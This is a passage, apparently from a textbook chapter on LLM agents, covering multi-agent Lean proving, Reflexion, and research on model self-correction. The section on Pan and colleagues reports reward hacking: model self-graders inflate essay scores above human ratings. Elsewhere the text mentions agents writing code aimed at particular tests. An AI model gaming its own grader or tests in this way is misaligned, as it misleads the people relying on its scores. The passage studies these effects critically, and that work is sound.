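They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent can look up which unproved statements are ready, take one and work on it in its own file. It can also search descriptions of existing theorems to find ones to reuse. Keeping the plan outside the agents' context windows dealt with two of the main problems in the failure taxonomy, repeated work and lost history.

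A proof checker provides a verdict that doesn't depend on an LLM's opinion, which neither CAMEL's trader nor its programmer had. If a proof has a gap, Lean rejects it and points to the step that failed, however confident the agent was. When Lean accepts a theorem, other agents can rely on its statement without reading the proof, and mistakes don't pass down the chain. Without this check, even if only one theorem in 10,000 contained an unnoticed mistake, the probability that all 29,500 were sound would be 0.9999^29,500, or about 5%.

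Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so an agent could define something wrongly and then prove a correct but useless theorem about it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes agents checking one another's statements for this reason, so the work still relied on the models' judgement along the way. At the end, a separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a grant to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the proof himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

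A second run used far more agents and no human direction. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave one lead agent and 999 helpers a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem. Instead of Prove2Me, the agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent submitted its proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first run and producing a proof a seventh as long.

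The larger team can't be credited with all of this, because the agents also ran on a newer model, started with 47 proved lemmas from the first run, and had a list of 59 milestones that already divided up part of the problem. No one gave a single agent the same two billion tokens for comparison. The thousand agents clearly made the work faster. A single agent working at the average agent's pace would have needed more than three years to write as much.

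### When more agents are worth it

Searching for bugs also divides easily, because agents can read different files at the same time. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and discussed their findings on a shared forum. According to 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws with about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The coordinated group seems to have found about three times as many flaws per token.

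Most of that advantage came from where the agents searched. The separate agents had instructions to search only the core folders, and about half of the coordinated group's findings were elsewhere. Within the same folders, the cost per flaw was about equal. But the two groups shared only 12 findings, so a developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has good reason to use both methods.

Several agents do worse than one when they have to share something and each works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent per user with one agent serving everybody in four simulated settings, including a shared budget and a group food order. The single agent got better results for the group in all four. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped with the budget, and preventing agents from ordering before they had read their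 messages helped with the food order. The failures were partly ordinary communication problems, which a single agent avoids because it already has everyone's requests.

For most tasks, then, a single agent with the full budget is the sensible starting point. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives similar advice and mentions teams that spent months on elaborate architectures before finding that better prompts for one agent were enough. Several agents are worth using when the parts of a job can proceed separately, a reliable check can catch bad work before other agents build on it, and the agents can see what has already been done. The case for them is stronger when there is a deadline or the job is too large for one context window.

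CAMEL's trading bot task met almost none of these conditions. The programmer agent wrote the functions one after another, each had to fit the earlier ones, and the two agents took turns, so using two saved no time. They shared a full history, but a single agent would have had that too. Letting one agent run the program would probably have helped more than adding a second agent to play a stock trader.

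## Reflexion: learning from written notes on failed attempts

Reflexion uses a single agent, which does run its code on programming tasks. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the software adds it to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. Shinn and colleagues call the note a self-reflection. Unlike a reflection in Smallville, it is always about a failure.

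### The loop

The actor attempts the task. For household tasks and web searches it is a ReAct agent, like the one that failed to use the desk lamp. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, using a signal from a game, an answer key, a set of tests or another call to an LLM. The self-reflection model, an LLM with its own prompt, reads the failed attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a new note. In simplified form:

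```
notes = []
for each trial, up to the maximum:
    attempt = actor(task, notes)
    verdict = evaluator(attempt)
    if verdict is "pass": stop and return attempt
    new_note = self_reflection(attempt, verdict, notes)
    notes = the last Ω of (notes + new_note)
    reset the environment
return attempt
```

The limit Ω is three notes for household tasks and questions, and one for programs. (The paper's own pseudocode continues while the attempt has not passed *or* trials remain, which would never stop on an unsolvable task. The researchers must have meant "and".)

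In the mug-and-lamp run, the agent overlooked the lamp beside the mug on desk 1. After failing, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would start there next time. On the second try, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. Shinn and colleagues report that an agent without notes needed six tries.

The note's diagnosis is wrong, though, because the order of the two objects made no difference. In the successful attempt, the agent again took the mug first. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location.

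The note about the mug also closely follows an example in the prompt, which gave the self-reflection model two sample failures with ideal notes. One sample is about a bowl and a desk lamp, in a room with exactly the same list of furniture. Its note is almost the same text with a different object, including the complaint about the order and the plan to go to desk 1, where the lamp was in both rooms. The paper's main illustration therefore can't show whether the model worked out the lamp's location from its own attempt or copied it from the example.

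### What is verbal about the reinforcement

Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action *a* in a situation *s*. It acts, receives a reward *r*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ. One basic rule is

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is the size of the step and the last term is the direction in which the action becomes more likely. Actions that lead to high rewards gradually become more common.

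Reflexion also has a policy, repeated trials and a reward, but Shinn and colleagues define θ as the actor model together with its notes. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns has to fit into one to three paragraphs of notes. A note can identify the action that went wrong, whereas a single reward for 30 actions doesn't show which one caused the failure. This difficulty is known as the credit assignment problem, and reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts to overcome it. People can also read the notes, which the researchers suggest would help with monitoring.

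The Reflexion paper acknowledges that its method has no guarantee of success. The rule above raises the expected reward if the steps are small and there are many samples, but a mistaken note can make the next attempt worse. The agent's learning is also limited to one task. According to the prompt for the household tasks, the model will need its plan when solving "the same task", and the agent starts each new task without notes. Conventional training, by contrast, is supposed to improve a policy's performance even in rooms it has never seen.

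The main experiments used several kinds of feedback:

| Test | Source of feedback | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | The game's completion signal and a hand-written rule | about 100 of 134 | 130 of 134 |
| HotpotQA, with Wikipedia search | Exact match with the correct answer | 34 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| HotpotQA, with the relevant text supplied | Exact match with the correct answer | 61 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
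| HumanEval (Python) | Up to six tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP (Python) | Up to six tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| LeetCode Hard (Python) | Up to six tests written by the model | 3 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Whether the purchase matched the request | 34 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

### Household tasks

In both the Reflexion and baseline runs, the game reset each time the hand-written rule counted an attempt as stuck. The model wrote a note before the reset only in the Reflexion runs.

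The agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, much as in pass@12, so this 97% isn't the chance that the agent completes a new task. Its success rate on the first attempt was 63%. The plain agent stalled at about 75%, but it may have had fewer trials. In the first version of the paper, a run ended when a trial solved no new tasks, which for the plain agent happened at the seventh trial.

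According to Shinn and colleagues, the notes helped the agent spot early mistakes in long attempts and, by recording where things were, helped it search a room thoroughly over several trials. The second benefit needs little insight, because objects are in the same places after each reset. A list of everything the agent has seen, compiled by ordinary software, might help as much.

Later work gives some support for using software in this way. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, cite an experiment by Dixit and colleagues on ALFWorld tasks where a reflecting agent had got stuck. Replacing the model's own diagnosis with facts that a program had extracted from the failure raised mentions of the correct target object from 0% to 86%.

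### Questions with an answer key

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One agent had to search Wikipedia itself, while another received the relevant passages and only had to reason about them. After each attempt, software checked whether the answer matched the correct one and gave the agent the result.

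The paper describes the agent that received the passages as correcting its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent never sees the answer, but the grader checks each attempt against it. The loop also stops as soon as an attempt is correct, so the agent can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, and its score can't fall. Someone who uses an agent to find an answer they don't know can't tell it whether an attempt is correct.

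When a question has only two possible answers, telling the agent that its first choice was wrong reveals the right one. One question in the paper asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent chose Doherty, learned that this was incorrect and then chose Craig, although it had reasoned on the second try that each man had been in seven bands.

In another example, the agent had to name the role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* is best known. It looked up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and gave his role. Its note on the failure recommended searching for Gorden Kaye again. On the second try, the agent ignored that advice, searched for Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and got the answer right.

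Other notes are better. One agent was asked for a series of battles and answered with a single battle. The note identified that mistake and named the campaign, which was the correct answer.

Exact matching can also mislead the agent. *MAR* (Ozer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search experiment with GPT-3.5, and reflection raised the score from 32 to 44 out of 100. The paper also tested a variant in which several critics debate each failure before a judge writes the note. In one run of this variant, the agent correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the answer key said "Stone Brewing". After receiving notes about this supposed mistake, the agent looked for another brewery, and by the fifth try it had run out of steps without an answer. On another question, the answer key said "fortnightly women interest magazine", and the grader rejected "women's interest magazines" five times in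 a row.

### Programs and self-written tests

For programming tasks, the model writes its own tests from the problem description, and the software discards those with invalid syntax and keeps up to six. The software runs each program on these tests, and if a test fails, the model writes a note and tries again. The benchmark's hidden tests score only the final program, so the result qualifies as pass@1, unlike the HotpotQA scores.

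Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, or from about 131 to 149 of the 164 problems, which is too large a gain to put down to luck. Ozer and colleagues got a similar result with one note and one retry, from 81.7% to 89.4%. But they ran the programs against the hidden tests, and if those results also triggered the retries, the 89.4% isn't a true pass@1.

The gain on LeetCode Hard is much less certain. The score doubled from 7.5% to 15.0%, but on a set of 40 problems that means six solved instead of three. If the notes made no difference and three problems changed result, with either direction equally likely, all three would go from unsolved to solved one time in eight.

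On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below plain GPT-4's 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues blame false passes, where a wrong program passes the model's own tests. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start from zero and replace it whenever it meets a bigger number. This works if the list contains a positive number, but returns 0 for [−3, −1]. If none of the six tests uses a list of only negative numbers, the agent stops revising and submits the program. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

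This explains why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but not why it scored below plain GPT-4. After a false pass on the first try, the agent submits its first program, which is the kind of program GPT-4 would have submitted anyway. To fall below that baseline, the agent must also replace correct programs with wrong ones, unless its first programs happened to be worse. It had many chances to do this, because 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. In those cases the test was wrong, and the model had to explain a fault that didn't exist. Shinn and colleagues consider such false alarms less harmful than false passes, because the model may notice the bad test and leave the program alone. That is plausible for any single problem, but false alarms can lower the score below the baseline, unlike false passes on the first try.

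### Removing the tests or the notes

The programming ablation used the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust, with GPT-4 writing the programs.

| Self-written tests | Notes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| No | Yes | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Yes | No | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Yes | Yes | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it went through every round of notes and revisions and broke some programs that had been correct. As with the false alarms on MBPP, asking a model to find a fault can do harm when there may not be one. Other researchers have directly tested the larger question of how well models judge their own answers without outside feedback.

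The row with tests but no notes is the paper's best evidence that the written explanation matters for programming. That agent got test results and could retry failed programs, yet it did no better than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial and error without reflection doesn't work on harder programs. But no result differs from the baseline by more than four problems. Even if notes and tests together had gained four problems and lost none, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16. The ablation makes a reasonable case that Reflexion needs both parts, but settling the question would take several times as many problems.

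### Two cases without improvement

StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. The paper suggests that only larger, stronger models can write useful corrections. This seems sensible, because the same model has to write the program, the tests and the note.

The WebShop agent had to find and buy a product matching a customer's request. Over four trials, the plain agent went from 33 to 34 successes out of 100, and the Reflexion agent from 33 to 35. The researchers stopped there because the notes weren't helping. They first attributed the poor results to the quality of the shop's search engine, and later to the task's need for varied exploration. In ALFWorld the agent can see which drawers it hasn't opened, but in WebShop it has to think of a different search when one fails.

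Some later models do better. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, gave three models up to six tries at each of 100 WebShop requests. Reflexion's notes raised the success rate from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 45% to 51% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Only the GPT-5.4 nano gain is clearly larger than chance. One case in the paper also supports the point about exploration. An agent with notes kept the same explanation for its failure through all six tries, while an agent without notes looked at a different product and succeeded on its second try.

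### Notes or extra attempts

An agent that gets several attempts and a reliable signal to stop will improve even if it learns nothing. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10% chance per try, seven tries give 52%.

Shinn and colleagues included plain retries as a baseline. They report that on HotpotQA, the baseline agents never solved a question on a later try after failing it on the first. If that were generally true, extra attempts could explain none of Reflexion's gain. The result is surprising, because the paper reports a sampling temperature of 0.7, which should produce some variety between tries. At a temperature of zero, plain retries would add almost nothing.

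Bai and colleagues got a very different result when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Over five tries, plain retries raised the score from 36 to 50 out of 100, and notes raised it to 49. Notes were ahead by a point or two on the second to fourth tries, then fell behind. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in six tries with notes and 74.6% in six without. The plain agent did about as well as in 2023, so most of the difference from the original result comes from the agent doing much worse with notes. This doesn't refute the 2023 measurements, because the model and the setup had changed and Ozer and colleagues' replication with GPT-3.5 still favoured notes, but it does mean that plain retries don't always fail for LLM agents.

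The records also suggest that notes help partly by stopping the agent from repeating itself. In the HotpotQA runs where notes were sometimes withheld, about 20% of attempts without notes exactly repeated an earlier sequence of actions, compared with 5% of attempts with them. None of the exact repeats succeeded, but most of the new sequences failed too, and the notes sometimes led the agent away from a solution. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 15 tasks only with notes and 13 only with plain retries. The highest score, 81.3%, came from hiding the notes at random a quarter of the time, although its lead over always showing them could be due to chance.

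An agent that simply retries also doesn't know what it answered before or that the answer was wrong, so comparing it with Reflexion can't separate the value of the note from the value of the verdict. Shinn and colleagues addressed this in an ablation on HotpotQA with the relevant text supplied. One agent saw its complete last attempt, including the verdict. Another saw the same record and a note, and scored eight points higher. Both agents could rule out the rejected answer, so this is the fairest estimate in the paper of what the note itself adds. The gain is well below the 20 points in the headline comparison.

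The eight-point gain is a net gain of eight questions out of 100. If the note helped on 14 questions and hurt on six, for example, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive, but confirming it would require a larger sample.

Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real bugs in 12 Python projects, having GPT-5.4-mini retry 181 failed repairs under several conditions. A plain retry fixed 29.8%, a retry with a written lesson 37.2% and a retry with the transcript of the failed attempt 39.2%. None of the improvements over a plain retry was statistically significant. The lesson was 1.7 points behind the transcript, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 points better, and it required an extra call to the model. An eight-point advantage lies outside that interval. The comparison isn't quite the same, because the lesson replaced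 the transcript here and accompanied it in 2023, but the result gives little reason to expect a large benefit from summarising a failure that the agent could reread.

The lesson did have one possible advantage. When Ye and colleagues ran the successful repairs against each project's full set of tests, three of 67 repairs made with a lesson failed other tests, compared with 11 of 71 made with a transcript. They made this check after seeing the data, and they hypothesize that detailed test output may encourage the agent to write code aimed at those particular tests. If so, it would matter for Reflexion's programming agent, which judges its work by at most six tests.

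### When a note is likely to help

A note is only as good as the model's understanding of the failure. In one HumanEval problem that Ozer and colleagues examined, the function was called double_the_difference and had to add up the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its note that the function should double the difference between the elements. Its next program followed the note and was further from the task than the first.

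Written notes often fail to fix the original problem. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised the pass rate on an open-ended task by about 22 points, but 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the same category of failure. That is only about 10 points more than expected, because some categories were so common that about 75% would have matched anyway.

Reflection helps more when the feedback identifies the fault. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break a large optimisation problem into smaller ones. Out of 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection solved 94 and a fresh start solved 67. Many of the fresh starts failed because the agent claimed without proof that its solution was the best possible, a fault that could be identified in the feedback. The reflecting agent also received its previous program, so the note doesn't account for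 all of the improvement. Reflection helped much less when the feedback showed only that the result had missed the target. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures mostly produced this kind of feedback, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

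## Whether models can correct themselves without being told they are wrong

In Reflexion, an agent receives a signal that its attempt failed, writes a note about the failure and tries again. Any of these three steps could have raised its scores, and the paper's ablations were too small to settle which did. Other researchers have since tested the steps separately and compared the resources each one uses.

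### Accuracy with and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and the same 100 HotpotQA questions as Shinn and colleagues. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the process as soon as they matched. In the other, which the researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model got no outside information and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The scores, in percent, were:

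| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with the answer key | Corrected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose with the answer key and fell without it. In one maths problem, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt. The next prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", and the model replied that it had made a mistake. That wording implies that there is a mistake to find, which may also explain the sharp drop on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look plausible.

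The researchers also tried three prompts that were more neutral on two other models. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by between half a percentage point and three points after review, or one to six questions out of 200. With the same prompts, Meta's weaker Llama-2 lost 20 to 32 points, so a leading prompt can't be the whole explanation. The experiments are strong evidence that reviewing their own answers didn't help these models, but the harm varied greatly between models.

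An answer key can raise the score even of someone who guesses at random. On a question with four options, the first guess is right 25% of the time. If the guesser learns that it was wrong and picks one of the other three, the chance of having found the answer is

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

Without that signal, switching to another option leaves the chance at 25%, because the guesser also abandons the first guess when it was right.

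The same arithmetic explains most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so two more guesses without repeats would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with two rounds of review. GPT-4 would have risen from 82% to 91% by guessing, but reached only 85.5%, perhaps because it often kept its first answer.

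Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In a test of a method called Self-Refine, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but the feedback step identified the missing ones. When the researchers put the requirement in the first prompt, the model's first answer included 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

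Letting copies of a model correct each other was less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same number of responses. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### Repairing a program or writing another

In programming, a failed test can show which input caused the error, which is more useful feedback than just "wrong". But a developer with working tests can also generate new programs from scratch until one passes. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with self-repair, in which the model saw its failed program and the error message, explained the fault and wrote a corrected version. Both approaches were allowed the same total number of programs.

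On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it divided its attempts between first drafts and repairs. With ten drafts and one repair of each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. Ten drafts are more likely than two to include one that is nearly right, and repeated repairs of a bad draft may all keep its basic mistake. These comparisons don't count the tokens in the written explanations, but counting every token led to the same overall conclusions.

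Poor explanations of what went wrong seem to hold self-repair back, as GPT-4 could often fix a fault it had failed to find once a programmer explained it. For 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, Olausson and colleagues replaced its explanation with a human programmer's and had GPT-4 write the repair. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6% overall, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition-level problems. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with seven of 80 for the programmers, and none of GPT-4's contained any expression of doubt.

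### Reflexion against simple retries

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion on HumanEval and compared it with three much simpler strategies. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.5 so that later programs differ more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

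The researchers also ran LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution, and LATS, which searches through many alternative programs. These are averages over five runs, with GPT-4 in its April 2024 version:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
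| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Reflexion cost about 60% more than warming and scored five points lower. It also scored slightly below a single GPT-4 answer, although the ranges of their five runs overlap. The gap was clearer with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where Reflexion averaged 80.2% and a single answer averaged 86.5%. Reflexion's best run with that version scored lower than the worst single-answer run.

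A buyer can use such a table to find the cost-accuracy (Pareto) frontier, the set of strategies for which no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. Reflexion is not on it, because warming is cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues also allow mixtures of strategies, which rules out the single GPT-4 answer. Sending a random 76% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same as that answer, $1.93, with an expected accuracy of 91.2%.

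In this comparison, the simple strategies used the example tests supplied with each problem, while Reflexion wrote its own, so some of its deficit may come from bad tests and not from its notes. A fairer evaluation of the notes would give both systems the same tests. Still, when reliable example tests exist, running them and trying again costs less than Reflexion and works better on problems like these. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks, since a single GPT-4 answer already solves most of HumanEval.

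### When the same model writes and grades

Essays have no tests to run, so developers often use an LLM as the judge. This creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times. Human readers with a background in the humanities graded the same versions using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts.

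The model's grades rose well above those of the human readers. The readers saw little improvement after about the first rewrite, and their ratings fell at the end. Grammar and punctuation were the only qualities that kept improving in both sets of grades.

When GPT-3.5 graded each essay separately, with no record of the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so leniency alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suspect that shared context leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds, so newer models may be less prone to the problem. Using a separate judge that sees only the current draft is still an easy precaution.

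### When a second look helps

Whether self-correction pays off depends partly on how good the first answers are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × r − A × h

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model fixes 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. If it starts at 50%, it gains 18 points. If it starts at 95%, it loses 1.8 points, because it has few errors left to fix and many correct answers to spoil.

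Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. It also produced some large gains, including a rise from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. But that model normally solves far more than 17.4% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, so revision may mostly have repaired incomplete or badly formatted answers.

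A task's structure also matters. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, included satisfiability problems (SAT), where the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going down the list. They compared this with reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The figures are percentages before and after self-correction:

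| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro (3 or 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The blanket claim that LLMs cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. On SAT, the five models tested changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, while on the other question sets the figure was as high as 13.3%. The strongest model gained little on the harder questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that it may already correct itself while working out its first answer. Its remaining errors may also be harder to fix. On the open BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed about 9% of its wrong answers, and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed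 24%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites another experiment with the same pattern.

However, Stav and colleagues compared the results of two or three calls to the model with those of a single call, so an independent second attempt might have produced some of the same gains. Where checking is as mechanical as in SAT, a short ordinary program can do it with no risk of error.

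### Training a model to revise

The models in these experiments had only a prompt telling them to review their work. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) changed the model's parameters instead. Simple forms of training failed to teach self-correction. Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained on wrong answers followed by right ones and on some correct answers left unchanged, learned to leave every answer alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers improved the first attempt, but the second was still worse than the first.

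The SCoRe method trains a model in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's, so that the model can't succeed just by answering better at the start. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. An answer checker supplies the rewards during training, but at test time the model isn't told whether its first answer was correct.

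| 500 problems from MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training changed the effect of the second attempt from an 11.2-point loss to a 4.4-point gain. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model mainly learned when to leave an answer unchanged, though it also had fewer errors to fix after training. On HumanEval, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained in the same way went from 52.4% to 64.6%, but most of that gain came from fixing wrong programs.

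Kumar and colleagues also compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5. This is better evidence for self-correction than a comparison with a single answer, but the model had been trained on similar problems with an answer checker. Such checkers are available for maths and code but mostly not for essays or business advice.

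### Lessons that carry over to new tasks

Reflexion discards its notes when it moves to a new task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reflection to write lasting instructions. An LLM reads records of several attempts, with their scores and any error messages, and rewrites the system's prompt without changing the model's parameters. The software tries the new prompt on a small batch of training tasks and keeps it only if the score improves, so it usually discards mistaken lessons. It also keeps prompts that do best on particular tasks, even if their average score is lower, because they may contain useful ideas.

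For HotpotQA, the starting prompt only told the model to produce a search query. The final prompt said that the second search should look for what the first had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of one parish and the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

On six tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The final scores are on questions that the system hadn't used for learning, so the lessons carry over to new examples of the same task. The developer still needs a set of training tasks and a way to score them, such as correct answers or unit tests, because GEPA uses those scores to choose which of the changes suggested by reflection to keep.

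In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) study agents whose tools return errors or whose users interrupt to correct them. They argue that a model's critique of its own work rarely helps when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, because the model writing the critique has already accepted that result. They collected 24,510 real error messages and inserted similar failures into 557 simulated services, then compared successful and failed runs to extract rules for recovery.

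To teach these rules to Qwen3-8B, the researchers returned a failed run to the moment before its first mistake and showed the model the relevant rule. They kept the new attempt as training data only if an automatic check confirmed that it completed the task, and they removed the rule from the stored prompt so the model would learn to recover without it. They then used reinforcement learning with some tool failures included. The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, higher than the other methods they compared at that model size. On AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents under disturbances like these, it scored 29.1, which was also higher than the alternatives but too low for unsupervised use. As with SCoRe, the gains depend on reliable checks during training, not on the model judging its own work.

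Prompted reflection without such a check still produces modest results. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested a version of Reflexion with recent models, including GPT-5-mini, and used an LLM to judge the agent's progress. On requests involving several devices, it gave little benefit for its extra cost compared with models that had optimised prompts. It looked more promising for recovering from failures such as power cuts and offline devices, although there were only 50 such cases for training and testing combined. An offline device produces an error message that the agent can react to, but switching on a lamp in the wrong room may not.

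## Voyager: an agent that writes and stores its own skills in Minecraft

Voyager keeps programs that worked and reuses them on later tasks, whereas Reflexion keeps notes on failures, and only while the agent works on a single task. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager in Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players gather materials and make things from them. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron and an iron one can mine diamonds, so a player who can't make one level of tool can't get the materials for the next.

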